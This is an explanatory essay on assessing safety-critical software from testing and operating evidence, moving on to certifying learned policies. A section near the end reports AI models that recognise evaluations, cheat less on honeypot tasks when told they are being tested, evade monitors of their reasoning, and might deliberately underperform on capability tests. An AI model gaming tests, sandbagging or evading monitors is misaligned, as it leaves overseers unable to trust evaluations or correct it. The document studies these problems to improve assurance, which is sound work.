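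### What a good track record is worth

For larger programs, an assessor might look at the developer's earlier projects. Suppose a company has built n similar systems in the same way and all of them turned out well. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this record can support a probability of at most (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next system will turn out well too.

The formula comes from treating each project as a trial with an unknown chance r of success, and giving every value of r the same weight at the start. After n successes, the weight on each value is proportional to rⁿ, so the average chance of success is

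∫ rⁿ⁺¹ dr / ∫ rⁿ dr = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Eight successes out of eight give 90%. It takes 98 to reach 99%, and 998 to reach 99.9%.

Few developers of safety-critical systems have built 98 similar products, and even this calculation is optimistic. It assumes that the new project is no harder than the old ones and that the old systems were good, though some may contain faults that have not yet caused a failure. An assessor could start with more weight on high values of r, but would need evidence to justify that. A track record can plausibly support 90% confidence in a new system, but 10% doubt is far too much for an airliner or a reactor, so the assessor also needs operating evidence.

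### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, with a weight for every possible failure rate. An assessor may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴", but not a whole distribution. Statisticians often choose a convenient distribution that agrees with that statement. If the test produces few or no failures, the result can then depend heavily on the parts of the distribution that nobody justified.

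Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by considering every prior distribution that fits the assessor's statement and reporting the least favourable conclusion any of them gives.

Bishop and colleagues developed the method partly in response to an argument they had heard during the assessment of Sizewell B. It went roughly like this: we are fairly confident that the protection system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, so if we claim only 10⁻³, we can treat that number as certain. To test this reasoning, let x be the assessor's doubt that the failure probability is below y. In the worst case, the system fails with probability exactly y if the assessor is right, and fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then

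y(1 − x) + x.

For this to be 10⁻³ when y is 10⁻⁴, the assessor must be 99.91% sure of the stronger claim. The Sizewell B evidence was not that strong, so the argument fails if it uses only design evidence.

A little testing makes a big difference, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. An assessor who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁴ (0.05%) must at first allow for a 1.05% chance of failure on the next demand. After 50 failure-free demands, this worst case drops to 0.057%. Further testing cannot bring it below 0.05%, because the assessor has not said how likely the lower values are.

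Assigning some probability to the system being perfect removes that limit. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the system is perfect and makes no claim about how likely it is to fail if it isn't. By Bishop and colleagues' formula, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand after n successes is about 0.039/n. This falls to 10⁻⁴ after roughly 390 successful demands, compared with about 10,000 under the equal-weights prior used earlier.

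These worst cases apply only to the quantity the assessor set out to calculate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the prior giving the worst average failure rate is too optimistic when reused to calculate confidence in a bound, and vice versa.

### From 275 million miles to 69 million

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death, which uses no evidence except the driving.

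In their main example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Before road testing, an assessor is 90% sure that they have succeeded. Let ε be the death rate the developers aim for, p the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and θ the assessor's prior confidence. If the test produces no deaths, the worst-case prior has just two points. It puts probability θ on a death rate of exactly ε, the highest that still meets the goal, because such a car benefits least from a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p, because a car that is barely too dangerous has the best chance of passing. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

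θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this equal to a required confidence C and solving for n gives

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε).

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

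Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other figures follow from the same formula. An assessor who starts out undecided needs almost exactly as many miles as RAND calculated, and a pessimistic one needs far more.

Confidence was already 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, before the car left the test track. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the 69 million miles only have to roughly double the odds, which explains the saving.

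Relaxing the goal of being 100 times safer lengthens the test less than one might expect. The test would take 76 million miles if the assessor were 90% sure only that the car was at least ten times safer, and 137 million if the assessor were equally sure only that it was at least twice as safe. But no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, and for claims within about a third of the goal, the method requires more miles than RAND's.

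### The cost of one death

Suppose the car kills someone just after completing its 69 million miles, and the company blames bad luck and asks to continue the test. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the car would need to drive about 1.5 billion more miles without a death to regain 95% confidence. A classical test that allowed one death from the start would take 435 million miles in total.

The death has such a large effect because it changes the worst case. A car that meets the goal might have a death rate far below ε. The death would then be extremely unlikely, so the assessor has to treat it as strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. The only limit on this reasoning is the lowest death rate any car could have, given that tyres burst and engines fail. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile for this limit as an illustration.

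That figure looks much too low. Given how far Americans drive each year, it would mean one death from unavoidable mechanical failure nationwide every 330 years. If the lowest possible rate were 10⁻¹¹, or 30 deaths a year, the company would need about 640 million extra miles instead of 1.5 billion. The lowest possible rate would have to be higher still for a record like Waymo's, which includes crashes that other drivers caused, because even a perfect driver can be hit at a red light. The 69 million miles do not depend on this rate, so the method is more reliable before a death than after one.

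### A new version or a new city

Carmakers update their software and move into new cities, and under the strict rule each change restarts the count. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to give partial credit for the old record, but the assessor has to state a probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, roughly a month's driving for Waymo. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The same numbers apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city and the assessor is unsure whether the roads there are more dangerous.

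The new version needs more testing than the old one did, despite an 80% chance of being at least as safe, because the assessor's 90% confidence that the goal was met applied only to the old version. In the worst case, the 10% doubt about that version and the 20% doubt about the change do not overlap, which leaves only 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal. Starting from 70% with no driving record would take 194 million miles, so the old version's record saves only about 20 million. An assessor with separate design evidence about the new version might do better to start again.

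A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. At 99%, the new version needs no testing of its own once the old one has driven about 93 million miles. But if the old record grows to many billions of miles, the amount of testing required starts to rise again. So much safe driving suggests that the old version was almost perfect, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

### When a clean record lowers confidence

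All these calculations assume independent trials. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt that assumption. Their model adds a second parameter to the failure probability x, the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so its chance of passing them all is 1 − x for any number of tests, and passing a thousand provides no more evidence than passing one.

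They considered three assessors with different priors, each of whom gave a 5% chance that successive results were positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence in a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. After enough tests, even a very good system with independent results would probably have failed at least once. An unbroken run of successes could still come from a bad system whose tests all give the same result, perhaps because every test was too easy or the oracle was missing the failures.

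A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example with 100,000 failure-free tests. An assessor who is sure that the tests are independent gets a 99% upper bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability of failure. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises that bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

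The possibility that the system is perfect helps here too, since a perfect system would pass any number of tests. If the assessor gives 70% probability to perfection and 5% to positive correlation, worst-case confidence keeps rising but levels off at about 93%. Reaching 99% would require reducing the doubt about correlation to about 0.7%, which more failure-free tests of the same kind cannot do. A few isolated failures can reduce it, because they show that the results do not all come out the same way, but the assessor then needs far more successes to make up for them. Planting known faults to check the oracle provides some of the same reassurance with less effort.

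Another problem arises when records omit the kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad found that if a car's safety monitor never fails, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes missed dangers from false alarms, but after one failure it can matter a great deal. In the worst case, a good monitor makes only one kind of mistake, so a single mistake of the other kind shows that the monitor is not good, and no amount of later success restores the assessor's confidence. If the assessor can set a minimum probability for each kind of mistake, confidence can recover, but this can take about 1,000 times more evidence than it would appear to take if the log recorded only "failure". These results come from extreme priors, and the minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ in the example is again a guess, but the results are still a good reason to record what kind of failure occurred.

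### Where the 90% comes from

The obvious objection to the result from 69 million miles is that it depends mostly on the assessor's initial confidence. If the assessor should have started with only 50% confidence, the same miles give 68% confidence instead of 95%. If the starting figure should have been 10%, they give 19%. Strigini (2025), one of the method's developers, accepts this objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writing that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it".

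A track record cannot provide the 90% for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, eight earlier models that met this goal would be enough, but showing that even one of them had met it would take about 27 billion miles without a death. For the easier goal of being twice as safe, each model would need about 550 million miles, which is still a lot but imaginable for a large industry.

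Zhao and colleagues advise against using falling rates of disengagement, when a safety driver takes over from the car, as a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to and miss dangers that happen to cause no harm, and they may become less alert as the car improves. The trend also doesn't show whether the latest update has made the car worse.

Ladkin (2005) doubts that developers can justify high prior confidence, because even the best practice leaves about one fault in every few thousand lines of code. This is a strong argument against expecting large programs to be free of faults. At one fault per 3,000 lines, a program of 100,000 lines, like Sizewell B's primary protection system, would have about 33 faults, although many might be harmless. If faults occur at random, the chance of such a program having none is practically zero, but a 300-line program would have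 about a 90% chance of having none. Faults also tend to cluster, which leaves more components without any. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components showed no defects.

The most credible source of a 90% prior is therefore the one Zhao and colleagues suggest, a small, conventional safety system that can stop the car when the main software makes a mistake. The assessor would also have to show that the system can detect nearly every situation in which the main software might kill someone, which is harder than showing that 300 lines of code are correct.

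Where the evidence is ultimately expert judgement, Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to elicit it, as American nuclear risk assessors have done, and repeating the calculation with any other values that experts could defend. For the car, that would mean publishing the whole table, not just the row for 90%.

### Staged deployment

When a system enters service, the prior only has to support a claim about its early operation, not its entire life. Rushby and colleagues point out that an aircraft type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, while the manufacturer may complete only about 1,000 before certification. They propose requiring only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If no failure occurs, that experience adds to the evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

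The table shows how this works for an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the software is perfect and makes the most pessimistic assumption about its failure rate if it is not.

| Length of the next stage, compared with all failure-free flying so far | Lowest chance of completing it without a failure |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 99.6% |
| The same | 97.4% |
| Ten times | 92.7% |
| 100,000 times | 90.0% |

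The last row shows the jump straight from 1,000 flights to 100 million, where the flight tests add almost nothing. If each stage only doubles the total number of flights, the chance is at least 97.4% for each stage, and 17 stages are enough to reach 100 million. At six months per stage, this takes eight and a half years.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have developed a similar scheme, confidence bootstrapping, for automated cars. According to Salako and Muhammad, the size of each stage depends on a worst-case probability of driving safely over a limited future period.

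If a software fault causes a crash every million flights on average, the first crash will still come after about a million flights, even if the aircraft enter service in stages. Staging means that fewer aircraft are flying while investigators work out what happened, but this helps only if the regulator is willing to ground them. The 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash, and the second came more than four months later.

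The scheme also offers a compromise in a dispute over RAND's figures. Derek Jones, a software researcher, called it silly to imagine a test fleet of only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation, not whether cars already in mass use had proved safe. A regulator who expands the fleet in stages only has to decide each time whether to allow the next increase.

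### Whether to give such numbers at all

Daniels and Tudor say that when mechanical engineers ask for a program's reliability, the honest answer is either 1 or 0. Software does not corrode or wear out, and it may contain modes that nobody expects to enter. Excel 97 contained a hidden flight simulator that opened after a certain series of keystrokes. They also complain that the usual models ignore the clustering of faults, although finding one fault in a component should make an assessor suspect others nearby. Before software enters service, they would prefer to see evidence that it is safe for its intended use.

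This argument is stronger against failure rates than against a probability of perfection. As Daniels and Tudor say, a program either has a dangerous fault or does not, but the assessor does not know which, and P measures that uncertainty. The evidence Daniels and Tudor want to collect would raise P.

Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that leaving the number out also causes problems. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Engineers often give the program a token value such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, it and the backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C, and the engineers have been working on the wrong part. Ashmore thinks an estimate to within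 a factor of ten would be good enough for such decisions, but accepts that this won't be possible for every program.

People who favour statistical evaluation also disagree about what it can show. Ladkin and Littlewood call it an increasingly important technique. Yet Ladkin (2025), in the mailing-list post *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, says that it cannot establish in advance that a system meets any of the top three safety levels of IEC 61508, and can only assess this in hindsight. His claim is too sweeping for systems that work on demand, because the standard's table requires 46,000 failure-free demands at the second-highest level, fewer than the 50,000 tests that EDF and AREVA planned for the UK EPR. It is much closer to the truth for systems that run continuously.

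Conservative Bayesian inference only partly answers the opponents' most serious worry, which is self-delusion. The method prevents hidden assumptions in the prior from making the result too favourable, but a company that needs the test to be only 69 million miles long can still claim the 90% prior confidence that would justify a test of that length. The original reliability claims for the UK EPR seem to have arisen in much the same way, but the regulator could challenge them because they were explicit. Littlewood and Strigini see a benefit in such calculations because they will sometimes show how little reason there is for confidence before deployment.

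British law requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. After Sizewell B, members of a British government study group suggested also requiring operators to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that they had done so. Bishop and colleagues, one of whom chaired the group, reported that nobody had taken up the idea.

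## What carries over to learned policies

Regulators trust aircraft and reactor software largely because of how people wrote and checked it. With a learned policy, developers choose the structure of a neural network, the training data and a measure of success. A training program then adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, until the network scores well on that measure. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that training appeals to aviation because it can produce functions that conventional engineering can't readily provide, such as seeing in poor visibility. The usual evidence about design and checking still applies to the code that runs the network, but it shows much less about what the network will do.

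### The usual evidence, applied to a network

Suppose the maker of the thrust reversers replaced the rule about struts and wheels with a network trained to judge whether the aircraft is on the ground. The requirement and the tests would still exist, but no particular weight would implement any particular requirement. The training data would be the nearest thing to a detailed requirement. If they included no gentle landings on flooded runways, whether the network judged one correctly would be a matter of luck.

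Tracing code back to requirements works even less well for a learned policy. In written software, this can expose a leftover maintenance command, because no requirement calls for it. A network may have learned an equally unwanted response, but it is spread across the weights, so a reviewer has no separate piece of code to check against the requirements.

Code review has a similar problem. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and reviewers can check it as strictly as any other code. They can also look for mislabelled examples in the training data or bugs in the training program. But a bug-free training program can still produce a network that makes dangerous mistakes.

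Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a learned policy, because one test can achieve the full coverage that level A requires. In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This is often the only decision in the code, and it has one condition, so MC/DC requires just one positive total and one negative. A single input to a network with hundreds of units will normally produce both.

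*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed measuring test coverage of a neural network by the share of neurons that at least one test activates, instead of the share of lines of code that the tests run. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that test sets designed to raise this share of neurons detected fewer defects.

Service history carries over best, because counting failures doesn't depend on how the system was built. Zhao and colleagues argue that machine learning makes operating evidence more important, since it rules out most of the established alternatives. The same conditions apply to that evidence as before, and a retrained network counts as a new program.

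But learned policies lack the main thing that let assessors draw stronger conclusions from operating evidence, a substantial probability that the software has no dangerous faults. An engineer might defend a 90% probability of this for 300 lines of verified code, but nobody could defend it for a network that recognises pedestrians, because everyone expects it to miss some. Without that probability or some other strong prior, the assessor needs the full failure-free test.

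### Proof and the ACAS Xu networks

Mathematical proof can show more about a network than review or coverage can, provided that the network is small and someone can write down what it must do. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible instructions. It has six layers of 50 units, or 300 units in total, and about 13,000 weights.

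A proof has to cover every input in some range, not just a sample. A toy network with two units shows how this works. Let its output be

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1),

and suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 3. Taking the units one at a time, the first term is at most 3 and the second at least 0, which shows only that y is at most 3. Splitting the range at x = 1 settles the question. Below 1 the second unit is off, so y = x. Above 1 both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

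A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Katz and colleagues (2017) built *Reluplex*, a solver that splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. They proved that 42 of the networks always give an instruction to turn when an intruder is directly ahead and closing, within a stated range of distances and speeds. Some proofs took more than a day for one network, and the solver found inputs that violated some of the other properties.

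Solvers have since improved a great deal. By the mid-2020s, the best ones could settle most of the ACAS Xu questions in seconds and handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. The large language models that companies now use as agents are many thousands of times bigger than those classifiers.

Specifying the correct answer may be harder than dealing with a network's size. ACAS Xu has inputs with a physical meaning and a table that gives the intended answer. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so proofs about image classifiers usually establish a weaker property, that small changes to a particular image won't change the network's answer. If the network misclassifies the original image, the proof shows that it will give the same wrong answer for the altered ones.

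Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs concerned single instructions, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed whole encounters. It assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flew straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. As with correct code written to the wrong requirements, the proofs were sound, but the properties they proved were not enough to ensure safety.

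### What the guidance asks for

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. It began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis explaining why the existing standards can't be reliably used for AI. EASA has developed its own approach, learning assurance, in a concept paper whose second issue came out in 2024. The table shows roughly what that approach offers in place of the usual evidence.

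| Evidence for written software | Nearest replacement for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Requirements traced to code | Requirements traced to data, with a description of the operating conditions the data must represent |
| Code review | Review of how the developers collected and labelled the data, and of the training process |
| Structural coverage | A separate test set that covers the operating conditions |
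| Proof against a specification | Evidence that small changes to the input don't upset the output |
| Service history | Monitoring and recording in service |

EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not ones that act without human oversight. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal rules based on this work. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which is a plan rather than a standard, proposes starting with low-risk uses and treating systems that stay fixed after training separately from those that keep learning in service.

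The joint committee's standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to give manufacturers an accepted way to certify such systems. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gives mid-September 2025 as the deadline for comments on the draft. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026, although EUROCAE had listed a target of 31 December 2026. Either date is too recent for products certified under the standard to have built up a useful service record.

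Carmakers have had published guidance for longer. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, requires evidence for each software component, including its safety requirements and tests. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition came out in 2023, prescribes less about methods. It requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and lists what the case must address. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims.

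These documents make it harder to forget something important, such as night driving. But as with DO-178C, nobody has shown how complying with them translates into a failure rate. A test set can't provide that rate either. Suppose a network classifies a million independent images without a mistake, which is far better than real networks manage. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the bound allows about one mistake every nine hours. Many single-image mistakes would do no harm, but we would need evidence about the whole vehicle to show how many.

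### A monitor and a fallback

The most common answer is to stop relying on the network for safety. Salako and Muhammad describe a "doer/checker/fallback" design for automated cars. A learned system, the doer, proposes each action. A monitor, the checker, allows the action or hands control to a fallback, which brings the car to the safest state it can. Zhao and colleagues point out that bringing a vehicle to a safe stop is fairly simple and may not need machine learning, so engineers could verify that part by conventional methods.

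This is an attractive trade. In the best case, the network can be as complicated as its developers like, and the safety argument concerns only a small program. The monitor might enforce a rule such as "never drive faster than you can stop". A car travelling at 15 metres a second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 26 metres.

If the nearest obstacle is closer than that, the monitor brakes. Engineers could prove that a program implementing this rule is correct.

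The proof gives no assurance about an obstacle missing from the monitor's data. In Salako and Muhammad's design, the monitor works from the car's state, the tracks of nearby objects and the proposed path. If the tracks come from the learned perception system and it has missed a pedestrian, the monitor will wrongly find the road clear, even though its calculations are correct. Its designers could give it a separate sensor and a cruder test, such as whether anything solid lies ahead. But a cruder test tends to produce more false alarms, and braking hard for a harmless metal plate on a motorway can cause a crash.

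False alarms are also hard to count, because when the monitor intervenes and no crash follows, the intervention may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad suggest using data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, but the result depends on a model of how other drivers would have behaved. Missed dangers are easier to identify, because the monitor did nothing to change the outcome.

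Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such safety arguments for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They divide the monitor into three guards, one each for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Developers must justify the claim that the guards are enough together, and list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might not hold. The method can't guarantee that anyone will think of the right defeater, but it gives a reviewer something specific to challenge.

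The fallback can also be the weak point. A car can usually stop safely, but not on a level crossing, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The Boeing 787's generator control units had a failsafe mode, and the hazard was that all four could enter it at once. In the Cruise accident of October 2023, the car stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then tried to pull over, which is normally sensible after a collision. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

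A software agent has a similar problem with actions that nobody can undo. A monitor can halt an agent at any moment, but it can't recall a sent email or restore a deleted database that had no backup, so it has to check those actions before the agent takes them.

Retraining the doer can weaken the case even if the monitor stays the same. Zhao and colleagues note that changing the learned part changes the set of failures the safety system has to catch. A monitor may have caught every dangerous proposal from last year's network, but this year's network may make new kinds of mistakes.

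### When the system can tell that it is being tested

All the test calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in the test as in identical conditions outside it. This assumption fails if the system can detect the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and switch on their full emission controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. No number of laboratory tests of the same kind would have revealed the excess.

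Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately. A language model can acquire something like it in training, because the text it learns from includes a lot about how people test AI. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra (see also Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

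Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is some early evidence that this happens. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in a "honeypot", a task that offers a tempting way to cheat, and then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate | Cheating rate with the added line |
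|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A ten-run test of Fable 5.2 would show no cheating almost half the time with the added line, but less than 2% of the time without it. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single honeypot, and peralice calls them very tentative. The added line was also the most telling of the prompt changes in an earlier post. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, though it had cheated much less than other models across a set of honeypots, so the honeypot scores alone would have made it look more honest than it was.

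The effect on a failure bound resembles that of an imperfect oracle. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it fails to recognise a share u of them. Then n tests without a failure give a 95% bound on the failure probability in use of

p ≤ 3/(un).

With 30,000 tests, the bound is 10⁻⁴ if the model recognises none of them and 10⁻³ if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises them all, there is no bound. Testers can check an oracle by planting faults, but they can't measure u as directly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already doing this.

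GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour its developers did not intend. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that alignment got worse, because the tests have probably become more misleading. His suspicion is reasonable, but similar scores can't confirm it. OpenAI is fairly open about the tests' limits. In September it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training. A model can't have been trained on those, but it may still recognise them as tests.

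Tests built from real users' requests are probably harder for a policy to distinguish from actual use. Records of actual use avoid this problem, provided that someone notices the failures. They can't replace testing for the worst failures, though, because those need to be found before they happen in actual use.

### An argument that rests on limited capability

AI companies have begun to publish arguments that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Several of its claims correspond to evidence that other industries use. Anthropic cites its track record with earlier models and examines the training process, much as ONR examines production excellence. It also relies on monitoring the models and blocking some of their actions.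 But the argument opens with a different kind of claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model is less dangerous, whatever its aims, if it can't carry out a harmful plan unnoticed.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

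An argument from limited capability is reasonable in principle. Like the NRC's approach to reactor software, it doesn't require a failure rate, which helps because nobody knows how often a model would misbehave. But each new model can invalidate it. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Recognition is also a problem for capability tests, because a model that recognised one could deliberately do badly.

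The review was also much less extensive than the independent checks ONR expects, in which outsiders examine the finished software. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

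METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered much weaker models, also relied on the models' limited capability. When METR (2026) reviewed the case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it gave some weight to the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident. The failure-free formula applies to this service history. Six weeks without a major incident would show, with 95% confidence, only that such incidents happen less often than once every two weeks on average.

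## Setting and testing a cost budget for a learned policy

Developers often train a policy to earn as much reward as it can without exceeding a cost budget. Suppose a company trains a robot to carry boxes around a warehouse where people also work. The robot earns reward for each delivery, and a run costs 1 if the robot hits someone hard and 0 otherwise. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write this kind of problem as

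maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the budget. For the robot, J_C is the probability of a serious collision on each run.

What a budget allows can depend on how developers count costs. Many training methods discount later costs, for example by 1% per step. A collision at step 500 would then count as only 0.0066 of a collision, so a discounted budget of 10⁻⁶ would allow one such collision in about 6,600 runs. If minor costs share the budget, it no longer sets a clear limit on serious collisions. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for research on safe learning, defines the problem with several cost functions, each with its own limit. The company could likewise give serious collisions a separate budget.

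### Aiming for a budget, testing it and meeting it

The company could claim that it trained the policy to meet the budget, that its tests were consistent with the budget, or that the robots in the warehouse meet it. These claims need very different evidence.

A claim that a policy was trained to meet a cost budget describes only the developers' aim. Training estimates the cost from a sample of runs, and the policy may still be over budget when training stops. In most of the tasks that Stooke and colleagues tried, the standard method made the cost overshoot its limit or swing above and below it.

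Test results can be consistent with a budget without providing much evidence that the robot meets it. For example, 1,000 test runs without a collision are consistent with a budget of 10⁻⁶, but a robot that hits someone on average once in 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of the same result. To show that the deployed robots meet the budget, the company needs far more runs, under conditions that match the warehouse.

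### How many runs a budget requires

The budget should depend on how much the company will use the robots. If 100 robots each make ten runs an hour for 5,000 hours a year, they make 5 million runs a year. A budget of 10⁻⁶ would allow five serious collisions a year, and 10⁻⁷ one every two years.

By the 3/p formula, demonstrating a collision probability of at most 10⁻⁶ per run with 95% confidence takes 3 million runs without a collision. At six minutes per run, the 100 robots would need about seven months of normal work. If the policy were exactly at its budget, the robots would hit three people on average in that time, so the company would want to do this test in a simulator.

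A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is much harder to demonstrate. With six-minute runs, the target is 10⁻¹⁰ per run, and demonstrating it requires 30 billion collision-free runs. At 1,000 simulated runs a second, they would take 347 days.

This speed is realistic. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that computes about a million steps a second on one graphics processor. Its four-legged robot moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, so a six-minute run takes 7,200 steps. About seven graphics processors could therefore simulate 1,000 such runs a second.

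The year of simulation would not show that the robot meets its target, though, if the simulator were wrong about just one run in 10,000. Perhaps a wet floor sometimes causes false sensor readings, and the simulator has no wet floors. If the robot hits someone on each of those runs, its real collision rate is 10⁻⁴ per run, or 10⁻³ per hour. That is a million times the target, and the simulator would still show 30 billion runs without a collision. Checking directly that the simulator is wrong less than once in 10 billion runs would take 30 billion real runs.

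### Why training barely notices a rare collision

A standard way to train within a budget is to subtract a penalty from the reward and adjust its size as training goes on. The policy learns to maximise J − λJ_C, where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty for each unit of cost. After each batch of runs, the training program updates it by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + K(Ĵ_C − d)),

where Ĵ_C is the average cost in the batch and K controls how fast λ changes. If the batch was over budget, the penalty rises, and if it was under budget, the penalty falls.

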